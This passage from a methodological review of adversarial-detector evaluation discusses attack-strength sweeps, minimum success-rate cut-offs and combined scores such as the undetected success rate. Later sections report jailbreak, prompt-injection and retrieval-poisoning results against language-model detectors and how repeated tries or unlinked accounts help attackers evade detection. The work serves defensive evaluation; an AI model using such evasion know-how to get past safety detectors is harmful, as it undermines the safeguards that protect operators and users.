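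An attacker with a large budget can still make a small change, so a fall in the undetected success rate at larger budgets doesn't show that the detector is safer there. In the table, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use the 1/255 attack, so the undetected success rate within that budget is at least 11.3%, not zero. The attacker can also choose a different size of change for each image. DeepFool does roughly this by stopping near the decision boundary. In Lorenz and colleagues' later CIFAR-10 test, its undetected success rate was 53%, compared with a maximum of about 15% for AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The highest rate across a set of fixed budgets is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker who varies the size could achieve.

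### How to run and report a sweep

Researchers should test several attack strengths, from one where the attack rarely works to one where it nearly always does, and plot both the attack success rate and the detection rate on successful attacks against strength. If the attack succeeds more than 95% of the time at both ends of the range, as AutoAttack does on ImageNet, they should say that the maximum may lie at or near the lower end. C&W has no fixed budget, so researchers can instead vary the required confidence and report the average size of the resulting changes.

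The curves also need a constant false positive rate, or at least a third curve that shows it. On MNIST, the two detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) flagged 100% of attacked images at every L2 budget tested, but they also flagged more clean images as the budget grew: less than 3% at budgets up to 0.2, about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. The detection rate alone would suggest that attack strength made no difference. The paper reports both rates, so readers can see at which budgets the detectors would be usable.

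An average over datasets can hide a detector's failure on one of them. *ReLATE+* (2025), a study of time-series data such as sensor readings, compared a Fourier detector with one based on wavelets, which also record when each frequency occurs. At a budget of 0.01, both did much worse than at larger budgets. At 0.2, the wavelet detector was about 100% accurate against several attacks, while the Fourier detector's average was much the same as at 0.1. The study traced this lack of improvement mainly to one dataset, BasicMotions, on which the Fourier detector failed at both 0.1 and 0.2. Plotting a separate curve for each dataset would show whether a detector has stopped improving or never worked on part of the data.

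If the detector needs attacked images for training, the researcher should train it once and keep it fixed throughout the sweep. Retraining it for each budget tailors it to the strength of the next attack, which an operator wouldn't know. The asymmetry that Metzen and colleagues found makes small budgets the better choice for training, provided the detector can learn from them.

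## Setting a minimum success rate for reporting an attack

A test that covers a range of attack strengths usually includes some settings in which the attack rarely fools the classifier. Some researchers leave those settings out of their results. Others use a cut-off to decide when a defence has beaten an attack, or raise the perturbation budget until the attack reaches a target success rate. Published cut-offs of these three kinds include 40%, 50% and 45%, and the papers don't explain the numbers.

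### The traffic-sign settings missing from Argos

Argos, the detector that Kiani and colleagues built, keeps part of the image, has a generative model redraw the rest to fit the predicted class, and compares the result with the original. If an attack has made the classifier label a "go straight" sign as "go straight or turn right", the redrawn parts tend not to match the real ones. This method can detect an attack only when the predicted class is wrong, so it makes sense that Kiani and colleagues computed detection rates from successful attacks alone.

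The experiments used 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10 and on a 16-class subset of ImageNet. Nine came from three L∞ attacks (FGSM, PGD and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum), each with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The other three were DeepFool, C&W and an adaptive attack.

On GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, they reported only eight settings. They left out PGD and MIM at a budget of 4, and FGSM at 4 and 8, because the success rates were well below 40%, too low "to be practical". The table shows the success rates of the L∞ settings on GTSRB. All the rates except the 48% come from the classifier's accuracy under attack.

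| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | left out | left out | 48% |
| PGD | left out | 58% | 90% |
| MIM | left out | 53% | 87% |

The paper doesn't give the success rates for the four missing settings, so readers can't tell whether an attack worked 35% of the time or 2%. It also gives no result for any of these three attacks at a budget of 4. On the ImageNet subset, that was the hardest budget for Argos, which caught 42% of successful PGD images at a budget of 4, 64% at 8 and 84% at 16. Its detection rates for FGSM and MIM also rose with the budget. Kiani and colleagues list PGD at a budget of 4 among the hardest attacks to detect.

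They also trained one part of Argos on DeepFool and PGD images with a budget of 4, and they mention no exception for traffic signs. They may therefore have used training data from a setting that they considered too impractical for testing.

The missing results could be harmless or worse than anything in the table. In the eight settings that Kiani and colleagues kept, the classifier and detector together were wrong on 4% to 13% of attacked images. Suppose PGD at a budget of 4 fooled the traffic-sign classifier 30% of the time. If Argos caught 42% of those successful attacks, as it did on the ImageNet subset, 17% of all attacks would succeed undetected. If it caught 81%, the least it could have caught for PGD at a budget of 8 on traffic signs, about 6% would succeed undetected.

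The omission also affects the paper's main result, an average detection rate of 80.7% over 32 settings on the three datasets. If the four missing settings were included, the average could be from 72% to 83%.

### Calling an attack defeated below 50%

In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) tested their defence with eight attacks on three datasets, giving the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. An attack succeeded on an image only if it fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, so their success rate is the undetected success rate. They considered an attacker to have failed if this rate was below 50%.

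By this rule, the defence lost to only two of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. Both involved DDN, an attack that searches for a small L2 change. The untargeted version succeeded 94.1% of the time on MNIST, and the targeted version every time on CIFAR-10. But five other combinations had success rates between 42.5% and 48.5%. A 40% cut-off would have given seven defeats instead of two, and a 25% cut-off would have given 13.

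Half is a strange threshold because an attack that succeeds almost half the time hasn't failed in any ordinary sense. Targeted PGD got past both the classifier and the detector 48.5% of the time on the ImageNet images, where Li and colleagues claim full success for their defence. Under this rule, a detector can also be credited with failures it didn't cause. Without any detector, FGSM succeeded only 27.1% of the time on MNIST and 31.5% on CIFAR-10, so it had already "failed" on both datasets.

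Li and colleagues argue that even the DDN attacks weren't truly successful. Their argument is reasonable on MNIST, where the average L2 change rose from 0.787 to 10.252 and the digits became visibly noisy. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 0.45 to 0.618, so they cite the computing time instead. Attacking 10,000 images took about 40 hours, compared with one hour without the defence. That is about 14 seconds per image, which would do little to discourage an attacker who needs only one image.

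Unlike Kiani and colleagues, they printed all 24 success rates, so a reader who disagrees with the 50% rule can apply a different one. They also didn't use the rule to remove settings from their oblivious tests, which include FGSM on MNIST even though the classifier still labeled 65% of the attacked digits correctly.

### Raising the budget to reach a target rate

In *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021) tested a detector that reconstructs each image assuming the predicted class is right, and flags images it reconstructs badly. They chose perturbation budgets so that each attack would fool the classifier on at least 45% of samples. For L2 attacks, where earlier papers had used very different budgets, they looked for budgets that would give roughly the same success rate as the L∞ versions.

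Matching success rates this way is useful in a controlled comparison, such as Granese and colleagues' toy example comparing two versions of PGD.

A minimum success rate can make detector results hard to compare across classifiers that differ in robustness. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, AutoAttack's success rate exceeded 45% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 1/255, but reached only 33% at 4/255 on a classifier trained on PGD examples. A researcher who tunes both attacks to 45% will therefore test the robust classifier with much larger changes to the images. Larger changes are often easier to detect, so the detector may look better on the robust classifier only because the attack needed a larger budget.

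A rule of "at least 45%" also sets no upper limit, and attacks with very large budgets meet it easily. *AdvCheck* (2023), which proposes another detector, states no minimum, but it shows how large budgets can eliminate low success rates. It used L∞ budgets of 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for BIM and PGD on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 and about 77 steps out of 255, on colour images for which 8 steps is a common limit. Across eight attacks and six classifiers, success rates ranged from 69% to 100%. With 51 steps, FGSM fooled two traffic-sign classifiers at least 99.6% of the time, whereas in the Argos tests it fooled a different traffic-sign classifier 48% of the time with 16 steps. *AdvCheck* follows good practice by publishing a full table of success rates, but its near-perfect detection rates are little guide to how well it detects attacks at customary budgets.

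A fairer version of the rule would use the smallest budget that reaches the target and report that budget for each classifier.

Kalaria and colleagues didn't meet their own target on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Classifier's error rate | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 40.02% | 0.91 |
| FGSM with a random first step, L∞ | 41.29% | 0.91 |
| FGSM, L2 | 34.20% | 0.63 |
| FGSM with a random first step, L2 | 34.72% | 0.64 |
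| PGD | 99.17% | 0.78 |
| C&W | 100% | 0.86 |
| DeepFool | 93.89% | 0.75 |

Four of the seven attacks have error rates below 45%. These rates are higher than the attacks' actual success rates, because the classifier was already wrong on 8.92% of clean images. If it stayed wrong on all of those, the four attacks fooled it on about 28% to 36% of the images it had classified correctly. The two settings with the lowest error rates also have the lowest AUROC, so a strict 45% minimum would have removed the detector's worst results.

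### No common standard

Researchers have no common standard for reporting weak attacks, and studies from 2026 still differ on whether to give a success rate at all.

*GraphRectify*, which adapts a detector to a new classifier, sets no minimum success rate. It reports results for all 2,700 combinations of dataset, classifier, amount of training data, detector, attack and random seed. Attacks aimed at its own detector reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9% on average, which the paper cites as evidence that ineffective attacks don't explain the detection results. This average covers four attacks, so it could hide a weak one, such as single-step FGSM.

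A 50% minimum would have left nothing to report for the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested, because the hidden instructions worked on the two language models only 41% and 43% of the time. Biswas argues that this low success rate doesn't excuse the detectors for missing injections, because they missed working and non-working ones at similar rates.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight detection measures for each attack but no attack success rates. Its detector examines how activity flows through a classifier's layers. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could make L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so most of them probably worked. Without the success rates, readers can't check this or apply a minimum success rate.

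In an older study, Granese and colleagues kept weak attack settings and reported how often each one succeeded. With an L1 budget of 5, their four versions of PGD succeeded on 45%, 31%, 27% and 25% of CIFAR-10 images. A 40% minimum would have excluded three of the four, and a 50% minimum would have excluded all of them.

### Few successes and noisy detection rates

The best argument for a minimum success rate is that a detection rate based on few successes is unreliable. If a detector flags 12 of 15 successful adversarial images, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%. If it flags 72 of 90, the rate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

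These are Wilson intervals. For k flagged images out of n successes, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler formula p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If a detector flags 15 out of 15 adversarial examples, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 80% to 100%.

The width of the interval depends on the number of successes, though, which a minimum success rate controls only indirectly. An attack that works 40% of the time on 100 images gives 40 successes. If the detector flags 32 of them, the interval is 65% to 90%. An attack that works 5% of the time on 10,000 images gives 500 successes, and if the detector flags 400, the interval is 76% to 83%. A 40% minimum would exclude the second attack even though its result is more precise.

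The number of attacked images can be small even when the attack probably works well. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their detector on attacks that don't need the classifier's gradient and tested it on PGD, where it caught 93.33% of the attacked images. Their percentages are consistent with 28 out of 30, which has a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98%.

Noise is also an unlikely reason for leaving settings out of the Argos results. Kiani and colleagues had 10,000 clean traffic-sign test images, and their classifier labeled 98% of them correctly. An attack that worked on 10% of those could have given them about 980 successes, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about three percentage points. Argos takes about 107 seconds to process 100 images, so it could have checked all 980 in less than 18 minutes.

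Even when successes are scarce, the undetected success rate can be precise, because it is a share of all attacked images. Suppose the 15 successes in the first example came from 1,000 attacked images. The detector missed three, so the undetected success rate is 0.3%, with an interval of 0.1% to 0.9%. The test leaves the detection rate very uncertain but clearly shows that this attack rarely succeeds undetected. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) describes a case in which the detector caught very few of the successful images but undetected successes were still rare, and calls the undetected success rate a fairer measure than the detection rate.

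### Dilution by failed images

If a study counts every attacked image, a weak attack's detection rate mostly reflects how the detector responds to images that failed to fool the classifier, which is another reason to drop weak attacks.

Failed images can't dilute a detector's results once a researcher has dropped them, so dilution is no longer a reason to set a minimum success rate. Kiani and colleagues had already excluded failures, so an attack with a success rate below 40% couldn't have diluted their traffic-sign results. The same applies to Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison of detectors, which also covers only successful attacks. Researchers who do count failures can report them separately instead of removing the attack.

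### Whether attackers would choose a better attack

Kiani and colleagues' word "practical" suggests a different argument, that nobody would use an attack that usually fails when a better one is available.

The argument for leaving out a weak attack is convincing if a better attack works under the same limits and is at least as hard to detect. On traffic signs, PGD and MIM at a budget of 8 succeeded more than half the time, so an attacker with that budget had little reason to use FGSM, unless Argos was much worse at detecting it. Readers therefore probably lost little when FGSM at 8 was left out. At a budget of 4, Kiani and colleagues left out all three attacks, so readers have no results for a better attack at that budget. An attacker who can't make larger changes without being noticed would have to use one of these three or something similar.

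An attacker who can choose any budget may prefer an attack that fools the classifier less often if the detector misses more of its successes. On the ImageNet subset, PGD succeeded about 82% of the time at a budget of 4 and 94% at 16. But Argos missed 58% of the successes at 4 and only 16% at 16, so the undetected success rate was about 48% at 4 and 15% at 16.

A minimum success rate can exclude the setting an attacker would prefer. In the CIFAR-10 results from *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, the undetected success rate against the image-only detector peaked at 11.3%, at a budget of 1/255, where AutoAttack fooled the classifier 49.6% of the time. A 50% minimum would have excluded that row, leaving 4.9% as the highest undetected success rate in the table.

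Shorter tables are a smaller benefit, and the Argos paper's tables got no shorter. They still need rows for all 12 settings because the other two datasets have results in them, so the traffic-sign columns have blank cells. *GraphRectify* summarises its 2,700 results in two tables by averaging over attacks and classifiers, without removing any. A researcher who needs space can move weak settings to an appendix.

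### When the attacker can try again

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose it fools the classifier 10% of the time and the detector misses 30% of those successes. The undetected success rate is then 3%. If u is this rate and the attacker makes k independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − u)ᵏ = 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

for 50 tries. After 23 tries it is already about 50%.

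The calculation assumes that each try has an independent 3% chance of success. This is plausible for a spammer who can use many different images, but less so for someone who has to alter one particular photograph, because a 3% rate may mean that the attack always works on three photographs in 100 and never on the rest. Repeating the same attack on one of the rest would then achieve nothing, though a new random starting point might help a little.

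Failed tries may also raise alarms. Let a be the chance that a try triggers the detector, and suppose the operator blocks the attacker at the first alarm. Each try then ends in an undetected success, an alarm or a quiet failure, after which the attacker can try again. The chance of getting through before the first alarm is

u + (1 − u − a)·u + (1 − u − a)²·u + … = u / (u + a).

In the example, the detector catches 70% of the successes. If it also flags 20% of the failures, a = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the attacker's chance is 0.03/0.28, or about 11%, even with unlimited tries. In practice the operator would have to wait for several alarms, which helps the attacker.

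Attackers can get around this. With ten accounts that the operator can't link, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.893¹⁰, or about 68%. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test images privately and submit only the ones that fool it. Each submission then has a 30% chance of evading the detector, and the 10% success rate only determines how much private testing the attacker has to do.

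### Robust classifiers and cut-offs chosen afterwards

A minimum success rate excludes more results for robust classifiers than for fragile ones. With a 40% minimum, a detector study using Redgrave and Czajka's two CIFAR-10 classifiers would report AutoAttack at all four budgets for the ordinary classifier, but only at the largest budget for the PGD-trained one. Most of the published detection rates would then be for detectors attached to classifiers that are easy to fool.

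The Argos omissions fit this pattern. Attacks were least successful on traffic signs, which Kiani and colleagues attribute to the simple images and clearly distinct classes. For the same reason, they expect Argos to do well in security-critical uses such as traffic sign recognition. If the attacks ran properly, their low success rates are evidence that the classifier resists small changes, and leaving their cells blank hides this from readers.

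The choice of cut-off can also affect how good a detector looks. Applying different minimum error rates to the seven CIFAR-10 attacks that Kalaria and colleagues reported gives these results:

| Minimum error rate | Attacks left | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 45% | 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The average AUROC is highest with a 40% minimum, because that threshold removes the two attacks with the lowest AUROC and keeps two with the highest. One of those two, FGSM, passes with an error rate of 40.02%, which is only two images above the minimum on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

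A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing these numbers could choose the most flattering one without breaking any rule. Nothing suggests Kiani and colleagues did this, but any cut-off from 40% to 48% would have produced the same table, because the lowest rate they kept was 48% and they say only that the missing rates were well below 40%. A 50% minimum would also have removed FGSM at 16, leaving no FGSM results on traffic signs.

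### Alternatives to a minimum success rate

Researchers concerned about noise can require a minimum number of successes instead of a minimum success rate. The table shows how precise the detection rate would be if the detector flagged 80% of successes, and how many correctly classified images researchers would have to attack.

| Successes | 95% interval | Images to attack at 40% success | Images to attack at 5% success |
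|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55–93% | 38 | 300 |
| 90 | 71–87% | 225 | 1,800 |
| 400 | 76–84% | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 2,500 | 20,000 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far retain 1,000 successful targeted examples in each evaluation, which gives a precise detection rate. But when the dataset is small, requiring a fixed number of successes also sets an unstated minimum success rate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an attack run once on each can't produce 1,000 successes unless it works at least 10% of the time. Requiring about 100 successes would allow attacks that work only about 1% of the time, though the confidence interval for the detection rate would be up to 20 points wide. If an attack can't produce even 100 successes, the researcher should report the successes there are.

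An attack that never succeeds has no success-only detection rate, but the result is still worth reporting. If the attack fails on all 1,000 images, the 95% upper limit for its success rate is about 0.3% (3/1,000). The same limit applies to its undetected success rate.

Researchers can also avoid a cut-off by printing the number of successful attacks and the confidence interval next to every detection rate, so that readers can judge. However, the interval covers only random variation in which images the researcher attacked. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detection rate of 38.8% on PGD images, 1,000 successes give an interval of about three points either way, but the standard deviation across random seeds was 5.6 points.

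As a compromise in crowded tables, researchers can print results with few successes in grey, with the count beside them, and leave them out of any average that needs precise numbers. This still requires a cut-off, but a poor choice does little harm because readers can still see every result. Greying out cells would also fit existing habits, since Kiani and colleagues already print detection rates below 50% in red, and Li and colleagues mark their failed defences in blue.

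*A Few Large Shifts* avoids the noisy detection rates that weak attacks produce by scoring the classifier and detector together. Its score is 100% minus the share of correctly classified images that, once attacked, both fool the classifier and evade the detector. A weak attack then contributes a good score, so there is less reason to drop it.

Researchers who still want a minimum success rate should consider how much it could hide. An attack's undetected success rate can't exceed its overall success rate, so a 1% minimum can hide an undetected success rate of at most 1%. A 40% minimum can hide one of almost 40%, which is three times the worst combined error rate in the published Argos results on traffic signs.

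Researchers should also fix the cut-off before looking at any detection results. *GraphRectify* does this for classifiers, rejecting any with less than 50% accuracy on a separate validation set before detector training begins. They could do the same for attacks by measuring success rates on validation images. Their paper should then list every excluded setting with its success rate, which would have added four numbers to the Argos paper.

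## Scoring the classifier and the detector together

A success-only detection rate has the same weight in a table whether the attack works 1% or 99% of the time, which is one reason researchers leave weak attacks out. The undetected success rate avoids this problem because it accounts for how often each attack works. Suppose attack A fools the classifier 20% of the time and the detector catches half of those successes, while attack B fools it 95% of the time and the detector catches 90% of those. The undetected success rate is then 10% for A and 9.5% for B.

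| Attack | Attack success rate | Success-only detection rate | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% |

The weaker attack, A, succeeds undetected slightly more often than B. Dropping A raises the average detection rate from 70% to 90% but lowers the highest undetected success rate only from 10% to 9.5%. Testing 1,000 images per attack wouldn't be enough to determine which attack is worse, since the 95% confidence intervals would be about 8.3% to 12.0% for A and 7.8% to 11.5% for B.

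Averaging undetected success rates across attacks can still mislead. An attack that never works has a rate of zero, so adding a few such attacks lowers the average and makes the defence look stronger. Reporting each attack's rate separately avoids this.

### One quantity under several names

Let x′ᵢ be the attacked version of image i, yᵢ its right label, f the classifier, S the detector's score and τ the alarm threshold. With N attacked images, the undetected success rate is

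u(τ) = (1/N) × the number of images with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and S(x′ᵢ) ≤ τ.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* calls this the Undetected Rate. For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ, where tᵢ is the class the attacker wants.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed the same quantity as the Joint Success Rate. They objected that a standard curve of true against false positives gives a system no credit when the attack fails to change the classifier's answer. Their labels are the reverse of the usual ones: clean inputs are the "positives", so a "false positive" is an attack that gets through. To get a single number, they choose the threshold τ* at which

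u(τ*) = false positive rate at τ*,

with "false positive" in the usual sense of a flagged clean input. A Joint Success Rate of 0.25 therefore means that 25% of attacks succeed undetected while the detector flags 25% of clean inputs.

Lorenz and colleagues use the product form, u = s × m, and call it the attack success rate under defence. The formula is correct only if m is the miss rate on successful attacks. In the 1,000-image example from the background section, the detector missed 44% of all attacked images but only 20% of the successful ones. Multiplying the 60% success rate by 44% instead of 20% gives 26.4%, when the correct figure is 12%.

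*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) reports SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that reach their target class and evade the detector when its false positive rate on clean inputs is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the attack reached its target class on 94% of images and the detector caught none of them, or that it reached its target class on every image and the detector caught 6%.

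*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) uses a similar measure, the confidence-thresholded robust test error. Its detector rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, which is set to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. The measure is the error rate on test images that can pass this threshold after changes within the budget. Because it is an error rate, it can also include images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

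| Measure | Where the alarm threshold is |
|---|---|
| Undetected Rate | At 5% false positives, or varied to draw a curve |
| Joint Success Rate | Where undetected successes equal false positives |
| Attack success rate under defence | Wherever the trained detector puts it |
| SR@N | At N% false positives |
| Confidence-thresholded robust test error | At 1% of correctly classified clean images rejected |

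All of these measures assume that the original label is still right after the attack. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, found that people often gave undetected images the label the attacker wanted, because the images had come to look like that class. The formula counts those images as successful undetected attacks, even though the classifier agrees with human viewers.

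### Why the false positive rate has to be fixed

A detector that flags everything has an undetected success rate of zero. One version of Lorenz and colleagues' detector came close to this on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. It missed only 0.33% of DeepFool images, and DeepFool always fooled the classifier, so the undetected success rate would be an excellent 0.33%. But the F1 score implies that the detector also flagged about 99.7% of clean images, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked ones. Their table has an asterisk in place of the undetected success rate.

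Carlini and Wagner advised in 2017 that anyone proposing a detector should report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. They warned that the same accuracy can describe a useful detector or a useless one. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, for example, 60% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches every attack but also flags 80% of clean images. One detector they tested had to flag 40% of clean CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of attacks.

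The same advice applies to combined scores. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* reports that DeepFool's overall success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.9% against the paper's own defence and 98.5% against feature squeezing. But Xu and colleagues found earlier that feature squeezing caught 77% of successful DeepFool images, which would leave at most 23% undetected. A different alarm threshold could explain some of this gap. The classifier or the attack code could also explain some of it, since the later comparison ran on DEEPSEC, the platform in which Carlini found many errors. Readers can rule out the threshold only if both studies give the false positive rate.

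A curve shows what happens at every threshold. When the detector flags nothing, u equals the attack success rate s, and as the false positive rate rises to 100%, u falls to zero. If A₁ is the AUROC on successful attacks, the area under this curve is

s × (1 − A₁).

This follows because the height of the curve at each false positive rate is s times the miss rate, and the area under the miss rate is 1 − A₁. The curve for a weak attack is therefore low at every false positive rate, however badly the detector does against it.

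Qin and colleagues plot such curves for an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded less than half the time at the usual budget of 8/255 and every time at budgets above 50/255. Requiring a minimum success rate of 50% would have excluded the paper's main CIFAR-10 setting, which the curve includes.

Their detector also shows that researchers can't always choose the false positive rate freely. It flags an image that fails any of three tests, only one of which has an adjustable threshold. The other two check whether the predicted class gives the best reconstruction of the image and whether the classifier assigns that reconstruction to the same class. The detector flags clean images that fail either of these two tests at any threshold, which sets a minimum for its false positive rate.

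### Which false positive rate to choose

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* points out that the best threshold depends on how often people attack the system. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% cuts the false alarms from about 50 per attack to about ten. Carlini and Wagner's 1% is therefore more realistic for a system that is rarely attacked, though many operators would need an even lower rate. Many studies use 5%, so reporting results at both rates makes comparison easier. Bryniarski and colleagues also report results at 50%, which they describe as an extreme upper bound because it would halve the classifier's accuracy.

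Measuring a low false positive rate accurately requires many clean images. If a detector flags ten out of 1,000, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With only 100 clean images, flagging a single one moves the measured rate from 0% to 1%.

The Joint Success Rate uses an equal-error threshold, so nobody has to choose a number, but few operators could use that threshold. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), the best defence had a Joint Success Rate of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps of an adaptive attack, so at that threshold it would reject a quarter of clean images. The threshold also depends on how often the attack succeeds, so it changes from one attack to the next, but an operator has to set one threshold before knowing which attack is coming.

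### Who gets the credit

The obvious objection to a combined score is that it credits the detector with the classifier's robustness. Consider a detector that flags inputs at random. If it flags a share F of clean inputs, it also flags a share F of successful attacks, so u = s × (1 − F). Setting this equal to F gives a Joint Success Rate of

s / (1 + s).

A detector that flags inputs at random scores 0.5 against an attack that always fools the classifier. Malinin and Gales call 0.5 the maximum, though a detector that does worse than chance could exceed it. Against an attack that works 20% of the time, the random detector scores 0.17. Lower is better, so this beats the 0.25 that their best defence scores against the adaptive attack.

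For an operator, this credit is deserved, because an attack that fails to fool the classifier does no direct damage and the operator deploys the classifier and detector together. But someone choosing a detector to add to an existing classifier needs to know how much the detector contributes. Printing the attack success rate and the success-only detection rate beside the combined score gives them that information. Malinin and Gales did nearly this in 2019, reporting the attack success rate, the AUROC on successful attacks only and the Joint Success Rate. They had trained their classifier both to answer correctly on attacked images and to show high uncertainty about them, so readers needed the separate scores to tell which part of the training had helped.

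The results in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* show how much can be learned from the separate rates. The paper tests a capsule network (a classifier whose units output vectors instead of single numbers) and two networks with more conventional designs. For each network, the detector reconstructs the image from the classifier's internal activity and flags images that it reconstructs badly. The table gives the results of an adaptive version of PGD on MNIST, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean validation images. The last column is the undetected success rate divided by the attack success rate.

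| Attack and classifier | Attack success rate | Undetected success rate | Successes missed (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, capsule network | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| Targeted, conventional, reconstruction from predicted class | 98.6% | 68.1% | 69% |
| Targeted, conventional, reconstruction from all activity | 95.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| Untargeted, capsule network | 88.1% | 37.9% | 43% |
| Untargeted, conventional, reconstruction from predicted class | 99.4% | 87.7% | 88% |
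| Untargeted, conventional, reconstruction from all activity | 95.1% | 70.5% | 74% |

Under the targeted attack, the capsule network's undetected success rate is about half that of the other two networks. Its detector misses nearly as large a share of the successful attacks as theirs do, so most of the advantage comes from fewer attacks succeeding. Under the untargeted attack, the detector contributes more to the advantage than the lower success rate does.

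Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the classifier's effect from the detector's. Ordinary targeted PGD, which is oblivious to the detector, fooled the capsule network 86% of the time, and the detector caught essentially all of those images. The adaptive version fooled the network only 50.7% of the time, because it also had to keep the reconstruction error low. The detector therefore helped reduce the attack's success rate, in addition to catching some of the successful images. To show this effect, researchers also need to report the success rate of an oblivious attack with the same budget.

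Scoring the classifier alone can be just as misleading. The same paper tested digits with altered contrast, a change not designed as an attack. The capsule network misclassified 92.0% of them, and its detector caught every error. The conventional network that reconstructs from all activity would score better on accuracy because it misclassified only 73.4%, but 49.4% of the digits were both misclassified and undetected.

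### Counting a flagged input as safe

Recent work on language models often combines the two scores without giving the result a special name. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, built FlowGuard, which detects jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model give a harmful response) in models that take both images and text. If FlowGuard flags an input, the model doesn't answer and the attempt counts as safe. Otherwise, the attempt counts as a success if the model's answer is harmful, so the resulting "attack success rate" is an undetected success rate.

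The table shows some of their results for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark. The last column assumes that the detector changes only which inputs the model answers.

| Attack | Success rate without a defence | Success rate with FlowGuard | Successes blocked (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful questions | 38.2% | 3.2% | 92% |
| Visual Adversarial Jailbreak | 51.0% | 6.1% | 88% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 58.4% | 14.2% | 76% |
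| Color-Based Substitution Cipher | 94.8% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Universal Master Key | 96.0% | 8.7% | 91% |

Against an undefended model, Many-Shot Jailbreak, which uses only text, is much weaker than the last two attacks, but it gets through more often when FlowGuard is running. Requiring attacks to succeed at least 60% of the time on the undefended model would have excluded it, and the worst published result on this benchmark would have been 9.1% instead of 14.2%. Yeon and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.942 and a false positive rate of 2.4%, so readers can see that FlowGuard doesn't keep attack success rates low by blocking everything.

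The prompt-injection results from Biswas can be combined in the same way. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and used the same threshold for the hidden instructions. Multiplying the 41% attack success rate on the larger language model by each detector's miss rate on the successful attacks gives undetected success rates of about 26% for ProtectAI-v2, 25% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 40% for the smaller one. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 therefore offers almost no protection. The false positive rate on ordinary documents could differ from the 1% on standalone prompts.

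A fixed false positive rate doesn't guarantee that a detector will work against stronger attacks. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studies systems that retrieve passages from a collection and give them to a language model as evidence. An attacker plants passages that support a wrong answer. On 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses with one planted passage per question and in 96 with five. A detector based on retrieval scores, with a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, caught 59 of the 60 successes with one planted passage but none of the 96 with five, so undetected successes rose from 1% to 96% of questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, so when five were planted, presumably few or no ordinary passages remained for them to stand out from.

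### When a defence changes the answer

The formula u = s × m works for a detector that only blocks inputs, because blocking can't create a new successful attack. Some defences instead remove suspicious passages or tell the model how to resolve conflicts between them, and this can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If P is the share of all questions on which the defence prevents a success and J the share on which it introduces one, then

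success rate with the defence = s − P + J.

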